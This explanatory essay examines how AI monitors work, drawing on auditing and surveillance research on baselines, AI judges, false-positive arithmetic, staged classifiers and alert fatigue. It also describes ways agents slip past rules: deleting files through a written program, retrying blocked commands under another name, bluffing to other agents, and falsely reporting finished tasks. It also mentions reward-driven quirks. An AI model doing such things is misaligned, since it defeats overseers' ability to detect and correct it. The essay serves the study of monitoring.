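| 6 deliveries missing every day | 1.2 standard deviations | 2.7 standard deviations |

Daily totals are better for detecting a sudden failure, and weekly totals are better for detecting a small, persistent one. A monitor can calculate both from the same records.

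### Applying the design to an AI agent

Conversations are mostly free text, but an agent's tool calls look more like transactions because each has a tool name, instructions, a time and a result. A developer can therefore write formal rules for them. The rules might forbid an agent from deleting files outside its project, connecting to an address that is not on an approved list, or starting another agent with permission checks turned off. Any tool call that breaks a rule is an exception, which the monitor can recognise without statistics.

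Formal rules are easier to get around in AI monitoring than in purchasing. An agent that may not use the delete command can write a short program that deletes the same files. The monitor then records two permitted actions, writing a file and running it. A developer could instead base the rule on the result and check which files have disappeared, but this requires access to records outside the transcript.

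An anomaly can help a reviewer decide where to look, but it doesn't identify what is wrong. Suppose 2% of an agent's tool calls usually fail and the figure jumps to 6%, though no single failure breaks a rule. Perhaps an outside service is down, an update has introduced a bug, or the agent is repeatedly trying to get into something it has no permission to open. Similarly, if refusals suddenly rise, users may be asking for worse things or the model may have become too cautious.

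Running the rules first helps here too. If they have already caught one customer sending thousands of requests for help with a scam, the monitor can leave that customer out of the day's refusal count. Any remaining rise needs another explanation. If reviewers find that it came from, for example, agents retrying a blocked command under a different name, the developer can write a rule to catch the next case directly.

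The forecasts may transfer less well than the rules. Kogan and colleagues had 100 days in which the purchasing process stayed much the same. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) mentions the launches of GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.4 by March, and a further model, GPT-5.5, by the end of April. A developer on that schedule may have to replace its benchmark soon after collecting enough data to set one. There is also little reason to expect an agent's work to be easier to forecast than hospital deliveries, since customers can give it entirely new tasks at any time.

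### How a baseline absorbs a slow decline

A monitor can respond to constant change by continually updating its baseline, the level of behaviour it treats as normal. Public health agencies have long done this when looking for outbreaks. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* evaluates a widely used family of algorithms called EARS. The simplest raises an alarm if today's count is more than three standard deviations above the average of the previous seven days.

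A baseline like this adapts within a week to harmful changes as well as harmless ones. For example, an agent's rate of failed tool calls might rise by 0.1 percentage points every day, while the monitor raises an alert only when the rate is 0.9 points above the baseline. The average of the previous seven days is effectively the rate from four days ago, so today's rate is never more than 0.4 points above the baseline. In two months the rate can go from 2% to 8% without an alert.

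In general, if a measure rises by r each day and the baseline is the average of the previous n days, the gap settles at:

gap = r × (n + 1) / 2

With a 30-day baseline, the gap in this example would eventually reach 1.55 points, and the monitor would raise an alert on about the eleventh day of the rise. But a rise of 0.05 points a day would still not trigger one, since the gap would settle at 0.775. Any moving baseline will miss a change that is slow enough. A fixed reference avoids this problem, but it becomes outdated when people start using the model differently.

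Running several baselines at once covers more cases. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that a large US retailer uses to find irrelevant product recommendations and search results. It compares recent scores with a 7-day baseline to detect abrupt changes and with a 30-day reference to detect gradual ones. The monitor has found two confirmed defects in six months of use, though neither is much evidence of how well the 30-day reference would catch a slow decline.

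Disease surveillance offers two further refinements. One is to leave a gap between the baseline and the day being tested. *Towards cross-lingual alerting for bursty epidemic events* tested algorithms that leave out the two days before the target day, so that current data does not get into the baseline. In the example above, this would increase the difference only from 0.4 to 0.6 points. Such a gap helps more with an outbreak that builds over a few days than with one that takes months.

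The other refinement resembles Kogan and colleagues' error correction. In *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data*, software automatically removed possible outbreaks from the baseline data, without waiting for an investigation. But if a developer carelessly filtered out every unusual day, the baseline would never adjust when customers permanently changed how they use a model, and the monitor would keep raising the same alert.

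Comparing a new model only with the previous one can miss small declines that add up over several models, just as comparing one day with the next can. OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time. OpenAI found the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4. It had unknowingly given high rewards for such metaphors while training the model to adopt a "Nerdy" personality. By the time the company discovered this, GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the habit too.

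Mentions of goblins are harmless, so nobody had a reason to set a baseline for them beforehand. People noticed them first. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation.

### Message, session, account or population

What a monitor can find depends on its unit of analysis, the thing it counts or judges as one case. For example, a single "little goblin" would look fine to any reviewer.

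| Unit | What it can reveal | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Message or tool call | A forbidden request or action | Context, and harm built up in small steps |
| Session | What the user or agent was trying to do | Repetition across sessions |
| Account | Repetition and tasks split into pieces | Groups that use many accounts |
| Population | Gradual change and new kinds of use | Rare cases and problems in small groups |

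Judging messages one at a time can make a deceptive agent look generous. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four AI agents choose among four rooms. Three contain food, and an agent that enters the fourth, the "death room", loses points. Only one agent knows which room is which. One behaviour the researchers looked for is bluffing, in which this agent offers to take the death room and then goes elsewhere. The offer alone gives no sign of deception, so a monitor has to compare it with the room the agent later chooses.

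For the click farm, the account is a better unit. Sumers and colleagues point out that developers usually find harmful users by counting how many of each user's interactions a classifier flags, and the classifier is likely to flag none of a click farm's.

Some harms develop over a longer period than any unit of behaviour a developer can easily monitor. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that they might distort people's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers expect such effects to compound over repeated conversations, but privacy restrictions meant they could only study each conversation separately. They mostly measured the potential for harm, not what people did afterwards.

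Looking at a whole population can show that something is changing without showing why. Sharma and colleagues found a growing share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm in the feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise could reflect changes in the models, in the kind of people who send feedback, or in how much they trust AI. The researchers did not attribute it to any particular model.

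Averages over all users can also hide a serious problem in a small group. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding tool worse in March and April 2026. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, another repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and the third told the model to write less. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline that was hard to distinguish at first from normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic's standard tests did not initially reproduce the problems. A broader set later showed that the instruction to write less had lowered scores by 3%.

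Dividing the population into groups would probably have helped, if someone had chosen the right groups. A chart of only the idle sessions might have shown the deleted reasoning within days. OpenAI found the source of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins this way. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely to contribute a mention as any other response. But users can be divided in many ways, and a monitor that tests thousands of groups will find some that look unusual by chance.

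### When the benchmark needs interpretation

When the benchmark is a word such as "deceptive" or "harmful", the result depends on both how the word is defined and how that definition is applied to each transcript.

Casey and colleagues defined deception broadly, to include leaving other agents uninformed. Their informed agents deceived the others in 73% of runs, and Grok 4.6 did so in every run. In 69% of Grok's runs, however, the agent either stayed silent or endorsed a plan that put another agent in the death room. Without that category, its rate would have been 31%. Casey and colleagues report each category separately so that readers can apply a narrower definition.

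When a developer uses an AI model to apply the definition, that model's judgment becomes part of the benchmark. Researchers usually test such an AI judge by comparing its labels with those of people. Simple percentages can mislead here. If 1% of transcripts are harmful, a judge that calls every transcript harmless will agree with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time. Many researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

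κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge that calls everything harmless has a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. In the retailer's test of product recommendations, two expert reviewers agreed on 85% of cases. They would have agreed on 71% by chance, so their kappa was only about 0.49. The AI judge agreed with each reviewer about as well, with a kappa of about 0.52.

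In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), too, an AI judge agreed with human annotators nearly as well as the annotators agreed with each other on whether a model's response was a violation of a given kind (kappa was 0.71 and 0.76, respectively). On this evidence, replacing one of two trained reviewers with an AI judge would not make the labels much less consistent. The labels could still be wrong, because people and AI judges can make the same mistakes.

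The results for deception are less settled. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software work, the best of three candidate judges matched the final human labels on 94 of 100 responses. The researchers chose the judge using those same responses, so it may do somewhat worse on others. Casey and colleagues' classifier agreed with human annotators on the exact category in 85% of cases and on the broader family of behaviour in 91%, but their sample had only 24 runs.

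*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that read a model's reasoning along with its answer. The monitor scored 0.92 against the majority view of human annotators on F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. But agreement among AI judges, measured by kappa, was 0.63, 0.60 and 0.39. A developer could therefore get quite different rates of deception from the same transcripts by choosing a different judge. The monitor also had the correct answers to compare with, which a monitor of real traffic usually lacks.

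Agreement tends to fall as a question requires more interpretation. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, AI judges and people mostly agreed on whether a response was a refusal and whether it referred the user to outside help. They agreed less on whether it had a sound basis in psychology, which the judge scored on average 0.56 and 0.94 points higher than the two human raters did. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow the norms of research integrity, found the lowest agreement on covert prompts, both among people and between people and AI judges. This matters for monitoring because people who intend harm have the most reason to disguise a request.

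Severity is also hard to judge. In Sharma and colleagues' study, more than 95% of the AI ratings were within one level of the human ratings. That is reassuring for a study of broad trends, but a difference of one level may separate a moderate case from a severe one, which matters when deciding which cases to review.

A benchmark that includes an AI judge also changes when the developer changes the judge. Nesen and colleagues revised their judge's instructions, partly to reduce the number of alerts. Its sensitivity fell from 75% to 58%, although the products and the definition of a bad recommendation had not changed. When they gave the revised instructions to two other models, one of them, GPT-5, went from ranking the recommendations fairly well to ranking them little better than chance.

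The flag rate of Anthropic's full monitor also rose when the company let it reason, and someone who saw only this rise might have concluded that the agents were behaving worse. A developer can guard against this mistake by running every new version of the judge on a fixed set of transcripts that people have already labelled. If the new version flags more of them than the previous one did, the rise in the flag rate probably comes from the judge.

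Casey and colleagues also gave the judge a narrower task. Three models from different companies separately labelled the content of each message, without knowing which agent had the secret or which room was deadly. Ordinary software then used fixed rules to categorise each run from the labels and the recorded facts of the game. The three judges' labels led to the same category in 346 of 392 runs. Casey and colleagues cite earlier research finding that AI judges favour their own outputs. Using models from several companies limits this bias, which matters for a developer that uses its own model to monitor itself.

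The same method would suit an agent's tool calls. A judge could answer a narrow question, such as whether the agent said it had run the tests, and software could check the log to see whether it had. The method would work less well for a conversation about a user's health or marriage, where the developer has no log of the facts to compare the answer with.

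## Why do monitors raise more alerts than people can review?

A monitor with a well-chosen benchmark can still raise far more alerts than anyone has time to read. Auditors learned this as soon as they built working systems. Perols and Murthy (2011), in *Information Fusion in Continuous Assurance*, knew of only two research teams that had reported on implementations. One worked at the engineering company Siemens, and the other built ten embedded audit modules into Great Plains, a Microsoft accounting package. Both systems were good at detecting anomalies but detected more than their users could process. Jans and Hosseinpour (2018), in *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst*, write that large numbers of false positives can incapacitate an internal audit department and are a critical problem for the adoption of continuous auditing.

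Even a well-made monitor can raise more alerts than people can review. Nearly all records are in order, so a small error rate on those records can produce more false alerts than there are real problems.

### The arithmetic of rare problems

Suppose a monitor reads N cases. If the base rate is p, then N·p of the cases are problems, and a monitor with sensitivity s flags s·N·p of them. The other N·(1 − p) cases are harmless. The share of these that the monitor flags anyway is its false-positive rate, f, so it raises f·N·(1 − p) false alerts. Precision is the number of real alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and N cancels out:

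precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

In a hypothetical example, a developer's model produces 10 million transcripts a day, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, or 100 a day. A monitor with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of them. A reviewer needs five minutes for each alert.

| | f = 1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless transcripts flagged | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
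| Precision | 0.09% | 8.3% |
| Review time per day | about 8,300 hours | about 91 hours |
| Reviewers working eight hours a day | about 1,040 | about 11 |

A reviewer who spent all day reading alerts would come across about one harmful transcript every twelve working days at the higher false-positive rate, and about eight a day at the lower rate.

Sensitivity hardly affects the workload. Raising it from 90% to 100% would add ten alerts a day, while the hundredfold cut in the false-positive rate removes about 99,000. For half of the alerts to be real, f would have to fall to about s·p, or 0.0009%, which is one false alert for every 111,000 harmless transcripts.

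An error rate that makes a monitor useless for one task can be good enough for another. Suppose the same monitor, with s = 90% and f = 1%, checks a register in which 5% of the records are wrong. Its precision is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0095), or about 83%. On a register of 10 million records, it would still raise 545,000 alerts, which is too many to read, but most of them would point to real errors.

### How auditors tried to reduce the flood

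Narrowing the rules can reduce false alerts, but it can also let real problems through. Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding*, give the example of a purchasing system that flags orders above $50,000 and suppliers less than two years old. It would flag a legitimate $75,000 order from a start-up under both rules but miss a suspicious $49,999 order from a supplier that is 25 months old. Raising the limit to $75,000 would remove some false alerts, but it would also let a dishonest employee place orders up to $25,000 larger without breaking the spending rule. Svanberg and colleagues add that auditors cannot predict how many alerts a new limit will produce without running the system again. That seems a smaller obstacle than they suggest, since an auditor can usually test the new limit on last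 month's records first.

At Siemens, users could turn off whole groups of controls. Perols and Murthy object that this throws away information, because the controls were presumably meant to detect something.

Aggregation also reduces the number of alerts. A monitor that checks a monthly total instead of each payment can raise one alert where it might have raised thousands. But if one supplier is overpaid by $5,000 and another is underpaid by the same amount, the total doesn't change. According to Svanberg and colleagues, the accuracy of highly aggregated comparisons can be as low as 50%.

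Perols and Murthy wanted to keep the detail and combine the alerts instead. In their design, software first links each exception to the things it concerns. A payment without proper approval might count against the purchase order, the employee who entered it, and the approval process that should have stopped it. The software then calculates features for each of these, such as how many violations the approval process had in the past week and whether they happened on a weekend. Classifiers trained on earlier cases use these features to estimate the probability that the process is out of control, and the software combines their estimates. The auditor can then start from one case with its evidence instead of piecing it together from dozens of separate alerts.

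The same idea could work for accounts on an AI service. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts and each customer has 100 transcripts. An innocent customer will have one false alert on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance of eight or more is about 1 in 120,000. If the monitor catches 90% of harmful transcripts, a customer with 20 of them will have about 18 alerts. A developer could review only the accounts with at least eight alerts and avoid nearly all of the false alerts.

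In practice, the errors would not be independent, because a chemistry teacher or a security researcher may set off the same false positive every day. The method also misses anyone who needs only one harmful answer.

Perols and Murthy presented a design and assessed it against general guidelines for such research. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports figures for a comparable system that combines alerts from computer security logs. In a two-day test, an average day's 422,509 events produced 4,732 signals. Software fused these into 85 alerts, and a language model then discarded about 60 of them. Another 21 signals were so severe and rare that they bypassed the language model. Analysts ended up with 42 to 47 alerts a day, of which only two or three were false. Fusion reduced the number of items by a factor of about 56, far more than the language model did, but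 it also made the system less sensitive. In a related test, one fusion method found 62% of what it should have found, and 58% when some of the logs arrived late or not at all. The test was also fairly easy, with about one real alert per 10,000 events.

### Ranking the alerts

Auditors who have too many alerts can read a random sample of them. Jans and Hosseinpour point out that this undermines the main strength of continuous auditing, which is that it tests every record. A random sample also contains, on average, the same share of real problems as the full set of alerts. Several researchers therefore looked for ways to rank alerts so that the most likely problems come first.

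In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Hussein Issa proposed suspicion scores. Auditors decide how suspicious it is to break each rule, and software ranks transactions accordingly. *Exception prioritization in the continuous auditing environment* (Li, Chan and Kogan, 2016) bases its scores on belief functions, a way of combining evidence that allows for ignorance. Breaking one rule might assign 0.6 of the available belief to "this is an error" and leave 0.4 undecided. Breaking a second might assign 0.5 to error and leave 0.5 undecided. If the two rules are independent, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 stays undecided, so the combined score is 0.8. Auditors then investigate the transactions with the highest scores and label each one normal, erroneous or fraudulent. The software uses these labels to adjust the confidence placed in each rule.

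Such scores depend on how well the auditors understand the errors they are looking for. If two rules measure much the same thing, their combined score will be too high. The system also takes a lot of work to set up, and its results become harder to interpret as it learns. According to the abstract of Li's dissertation, a simulated experiment showed that the method had the potential to rank exceptions effectively.

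The method in *A predictive ordered logistic regression model as a tool for quality review* (Issa and Kogan, 2014) needed less expert judgment. It used past data from a multinational consumer products company to predict how internal auditors would rate the risk of each control, then ranked the ratings that differed from the prediction. This helped reviewers concentrate on the more problematic audits.

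Rozario and Issa (2020) tested suspicion scores on duplicate payments in a US county. Svanberg and colleagues report that auditors who checked only the top 15% of alerts could find between four-sevenths and three-quarters of the real errors. One set of 6,980 alerts contained seven real errors, four of which were among the 800 highest-ranked alerts. A random 800 would contain 0.8 on average, so ranking helped reviewers find about five times as many errors in the same number of alerts. The other 796 alerts they reviewed would still be false, and they would miss three real errors. Because there were only seven errors, the result is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the share found of about 18% to 90%.

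### Choosing a threshold on a pension register

Svanberg and colleagues used machine learning to derive the scores from past errors. They worked with the Swedish agency that administers occupational pensions for 1.1 million current and former government employees. Employers must report when somebody leaves a job. Some do not, and the agency may then go on recording the person as employed for years.

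The researchers had data on 131,039 people, with more than 130 indicators such as type of contract, salary and reasons for absence. For 6,538 of them, or about 5%, somebody had later corrected a termination date. The researchers used these corrections as examples of errors to train XGBoost, a program that builds a series of decision trees, each built to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones. They tested it on records not used in training. The program gives each record a probability of error and raises an alert if that probability is above a threshold the auditor chooses.

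The numbers of alerts below, apart from the last, follow from the precision and sensitivity that Svanberg and colleagues report.

| Threshold | Precision | Sensitivity | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 26% | 70% | about 17,600 |
| 0.20 | 36% | 51% | about 9,300 |
| 0.30 | 53% | 29% | about 3,600 |
| 0.40 | 65% | 23% | about 2,300 |
| 0.50 | 73% | 18% | 1,612 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.10 finds almost four times as many errors but produces eleven times as many alerts. The best threshold depends on how much a review costs and how much finding an error is worth, and the researchers had neither figure. An audit department without these figures can still choose a starting threshold based on how many alerts it has time to read.

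The true precision may be higher than the table shows, because some of the "false" alerts could be errors nobody has corrected yet. The sensitivity covers only errors that somebody eventually noticed, and the program may be worse at finding the rest. The researchers treated the register as a fixed set of records, so the study does not show how well the thresholds would work as new data came in.

Anyone with a ranked list can stop after the first fifty alerts, so Svanberg and colleagues exaggerate somewhat when they claim that no earlier method gives auditors this much control over how many alerts they review. The program does add an estimate of how likely each alert is to be real and the expected trade-off at every threshold. The researchers also used a technique called SHAP to show how much each indicator contributed to a score. One employer's records turned out to be unusually reliable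 and another's unusually poor. An auditor could raise this with the second employer, which might prevent more errors than reviewing its records one by one.

### When the problem is far rarer

Svanberg and colleagues say their method needs at least 1,000 labelled errors and an error rate above 1%. They advise against using it when the error rate is below 0.5% or business processes change quickly. They consider it impossible to train an effective model for fraud, which they say makes up less than 0.01% of cases.

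In the formula, precision depends heavily on the base rate. At a threshold of 0.50, the program wrongly flagged 435 of the 124,501 records that it should have left alone, a false-positive rate (f) of 0.35%. If it had the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on a problem that affects 1 case in 100,000, its precision would fall from 73% to 0.05%, and a reviewer would read about 1,900 alerts for each real one.

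Some failures of AI agents are common enough for the auditors' method. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for runs in which an agent wrongly reports that it has finished a task. A detector that flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs found 72% of these false successes. Half of the flagged runs were false successes, which implies that about 7% of all runs were. This detector used XGBoost too, with little more than word frequencies as its input. The best AI judge found only 13% of the false successes at the same flag rate, because judges tended to rate a run as successful when the agent sounded confident.

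Serious misbehaviour may be very rare. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four break-ins, or roughly one per 120 million. Most of these transcripts came from testing and training, so the rate in deployment could be different. But at one per 120 million, even a monitor with s = 90% and f = 0.01% would raise about 13,000 false alerts for each real one. Four incidents are also far fewer than 1,000 labelled errors.

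Developers make up for the shortage of labels by deliberately getting models to misbehave. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor for the developer Reflection AI on more than a million labelled pieces of agent transcripts. Many came from an automated attacker that tried to get models to help with hacking, and a language model supplied the labels. This method provides enough labels, but the monitor may still fail on kinds of misuse that neither the attacker nor the data suppliers covered.

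It also changes what the scores mean. Alfano and colleagues gave harmful and harmless pieces equal weight in training, which is sensible when one kind would otherwise dominate. If half of all pieces are harmful, a well-calibrated score of 0.99 from such a monitor means the odds that a piece is harmful are 99 to 1. If only 1 in 100,000 is harmful, the odds are 99 to 99,999, or a probability of about 0.1%. Developers can still use the scores to rank alerts, but unlike the pension auditors, they can't read a score as the probability that an alert is real.

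A developer can also raise the base rate by monitoring only the traffic where problems are more likely. In the invented example, suppose that 1% of the traffic, perhaps from agents that can change important systems, contains half of the 100 harmful transcripts. A monitor with s = 90% and f = 0.01% would then flag 45 of those 50, along with about ten harmless ones, so its precision would be 82%. The other 50 harmful transcripts would not be monitored.

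### Staged classifiers

Developers mostly rely on several classifiers run in sequence. The first uses little compute and checks everything, and a more accurate one checks only what the first flags as suspicious. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can tolerate more false positives because a flag at that stage does not directly cause a refusal.

*Agentic Security* (2026) shows that if the two stages make independent errors, their sensitivities multiply, and so do their false-positive rates. Suppose each stage has a sensitivity of 95%, and the first wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts and the second 0.2%. Together they have a sensitivity of about 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% × 0.2% = 0.01%. This matches the better monitor in the first example, which neither stage could do alone.

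But the two stages' errors often have the same cause. If the second stage also flags 20% of the first stage's false positives, the combined false positive rate is 1%, and the developer is back to 100,000 alerts a day. *Agentic Security* warns that this tends to happen when both stages use the same family of models with different instructions, and calls the result "one detector with extra latency". It recommends using a model from another company, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule that the first model cannot fool.

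*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system for Anthropic that uses a different kind of evidence: activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads these activations. The second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate language model that reads the conversation. When testers tried to extract dangerous information about weapons, the probe and a language model agreed less closely than two language models did, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

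The researchers ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of it, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The paper defines the refusal rate as a share of all queries, though Anthropic describes it as the rate on harmless ones. Because harmful queries are very rare, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. It could be lower, since some of the refusals may have been correct.

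Anthropic also presents the figure as an 87% improvement on its first system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had reported that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. But Cunningham and colleagues give a refusal rate of 0.073% for the previous generation, which makes the improvement about a third. An intermediate version without the probe refused 0.036% of queries. The final system refused slightly more queries, harmless or harmful, than that version, but it needed much less compute and testers found it harder to defeat.

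Other monitors flag very different shares of what they read. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold so that the monitor flagged at most 5% of a set of harmless agent transcripts. It then caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. They had chosen difficult harmless cases, so the monitor should flag a smaller share of ordinary traffic. Anthropic's later scan of its contractors' 133 million exchanges had a far lower rate. According to The Next Web, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

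| Monitor | Reported rate | Flags in 10 million cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alfano and colleagues | At most 5% of difficult harmless transcripts | Up to 500,000 |
| First Constitutional Classifiers | 0.38% more refusals | 38,000 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, first stage | 5.5% of traffic | 550,000 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, both stages | 0.05% of queries | 5,000 |
| Scan of contractors' exchanges | 1,197 flags in 133 million | 90 |

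These rates count different things, so they can't be used to rank the monitors. They show how much a developer can change the number of alerts. The contractor scan produced few enough flags for people to read, but its sensitivity is unknown. Its precision depends on what counts as a real problem. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in the 62 flags that did not come from safety testing, but many of the flags from safety testing may have been correct, since testers ask for harmful content on purpose.

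Low false-positive rates are also hard to verify. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service that detects harmful text, estimates precision for base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, all at least a thousand times the base rate in the invented example. Where the service made no false positives, the simple estimate of precision is 100%, so the study also calculates a cautious figure from the upper end of the confidence interval for f. As a rule of thumb, if a monitor makes no false positives on n harmless cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. Showing that f is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless transcripts without a false alert.

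### Estimating what the monitor missed

Reviewing alerts can establish a monitor's precision but not its sensitivity. The auditors' solution is to also review a random sample of the unflagged records, which would work well on the pension register. At a threshold of 0.50, the program missed 5,361 of the known errors, and these made up 4.1% of the records it did not flag. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged records would contain about 41 errors, enough for a reasonable estimate of how many the program missed.

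In the invented example, the monitor misses ten harmful transcripts a day, or about one in a million of those it does not flag. Reviewers would have to read about three million unflagged transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding one, which would take 250,000 hours at five minutes each. If they read only 3,000 and found nothing harmful, the monitor could still be missing up to 10,000 harmful transcripts a day, compared with the 90 it caught.

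Taking most of the sample from transcripts that scored just below the threshold is more efficient. If five of the ten misses are among the 10,000 transcripts with the next-highest scores, reviewers have a 95% chance of finding at least one by reading 4,500 of them, which takes about 375 hours. Reviewers also need to read at least a few low-scoring transcripts, because an attack that completely evades the monitor will get a low score.

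An AI model can read much larger samples than people can. In the contractor scan, Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written during the affected period, which avoided sampling error. But the estimate will be too low if the second model misses the same things as the first, so the advice to use a different kind of model for the second stage applies here too.

As an easier check, Perols and Murthy suggest that their software could keep the raw exceptions alongside its final decisions, so that auditors could review some by hand and see whether it had discarded anything important. A developer could do the same with transcripts that one monitor flags but later filters discard. Real problems should be much more common among these than in ordinary traffic, because a monitor has already flagged them. At Anthropic, regularly reviewing a sample of these transcripts might have revealed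 the two deletions of computing jobs that the company's full internal pipeline missed.

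## What happens to reviewers when most alerts are false?

Because real problems are so rare, most alerts that reach a person may be false, even after software has ranked and filtered them. Writers on auditing commonly say that this causes alert fatigue, but few measure it. For *Reducing Barriers to Adoption of CCM Through Alarm Management*, Best, Singh and Halliday (2023) interviewed six assurance professionals in Australia about continuous controls monitoring (CCM). One said that people switch alarms off when there are too many. The paper also mentions a concern at Siemens that auditors would ignore alarms or switch them off, and suggests fatigue as a possible reason. Neither example includes a count of the real problems that people missed as a result.

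Researchers in psychology, medicine and computer security have better data. Their results suggest that "alert fatigue" covers at least three different effects, and that a remedy for one can make another worse.

### Overload, distrust and over-reliance

Overload occurs when a reviewer has more alerts than they have time to read. Distrust, also called the cry-wolf effect, occurs when a reviewer has seen so many false alerts that a new one no longer seems worth much attention. Over-reliance, which is nearly the opposite of distrust, occurs when a tool has been right so often that the reviewer stops checking it.

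| Effect | What the reviewer misses | When it is worst |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Real alerts left unread or only skimmed | On busy days |
| Distrust | Real alerts dismissed as false | For types of alert that are usually false, even on quiet days |
| Over-reliance | Problems the monitor did not flag, and mistakes in its verdicts | When the monitor has a good record |

Hiring more reviewers should reduce overload, but the new reviewers will soon learn to distrust the same alerts. Making the monitor more precise should reduce that distrust, though reviewers may then accept its results too readily.

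Reviewers can distrust alerts without feeling fatigued. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant said that staff didn't rely on their record system's alerts because the alerts were ineffective, "so there's no fatigue involved". A manager who only asked reviewers how tired they were would miss this distrust.

### Experiments with unreliable alarms

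In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 undergraduates worked on a demanding task while being interrupted by alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so when a quarter were true, they responded to about a quarter. The other 10% responded to either all of the alarms or none.

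Someone who responds to a quarter of the alarms, and can't tell which are true, will miss three-quarters of the true ones. In the earlier example of a developer with 10 million transcripts a day, the better monitor raised about 1,090 alerts, of which 90 were real, a precision of about 8%. Reviewers who read only that share of the alerts would read about 90 and find seven harmful transcripts. This assumes that people behave the same way at a precision of 8%, far below anything the students faced.

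Reviewers can open a transcript to see whether an alert is real, and being able to check seems to make people much less likely to ignore alerts. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in which participants ran a simulated chemical plant with alarms whose precision ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants couldn't check an alarm, they ignored many of the less precise ones. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. But they went back to ignoring alarms when the researchers made their other task harder. If transcript review works similarly, reviewers may cope with low precision as long as they have enough time for each case.

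Schuler also combined the results of 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once with help from an imperfect tool. For every 10-point rise in an alarm's precision, people accepted it without checking about 7 points more often and checked it about 5 points less often. Above roughly 70% precision, they accepted alarms without checking more often than they checked them. People also checked less when the absence of an alarm was more trustworthy. The figures for checking are rough because they come from only three articles on alarms and two on the absence of alarms.

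Most of the alerts that transcript reviewers see may be false, while almost every transcript the monitor doesn't flag is harmless. These experiments suggest that reviewers will be tempted to dismiss alerts and will hardly ever look at unflagged transcripts. Ignoring any particular unflagged transcript is sensible, but if everyone ignores all of them, nobody will notice when the monitor starts missing a new kind of problem.

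In a well-known analysis of 35 results from 20 studies, Wickens and Dixon (2007) found that a tool had to be right about 70% of the time to be worth using. Below that, people did worse with it than without it. This figure is easy to misapply to alerts because it counts all of the tool's judgments, including the cases it correctly did not flag. The worse monitor in the earlier example was right about 99% of the time, yet only one in 1,100 of its alerts was real. Schuler also notes that researchers make hazards much more common in the laboratory than they are in real life.

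False alerts can still be worth having. In another experiment that Schuler describes, student pilots used a warning system that was right 75% of the time. They did better when it made four false alarms for every miss than when it made equal numbers of each.

### Doctors and repeated warnings

Electronic health records show doctors so many warnings that researchers can study the responses without running an experiment. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years. The software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, such as a notice that a patient was due for a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

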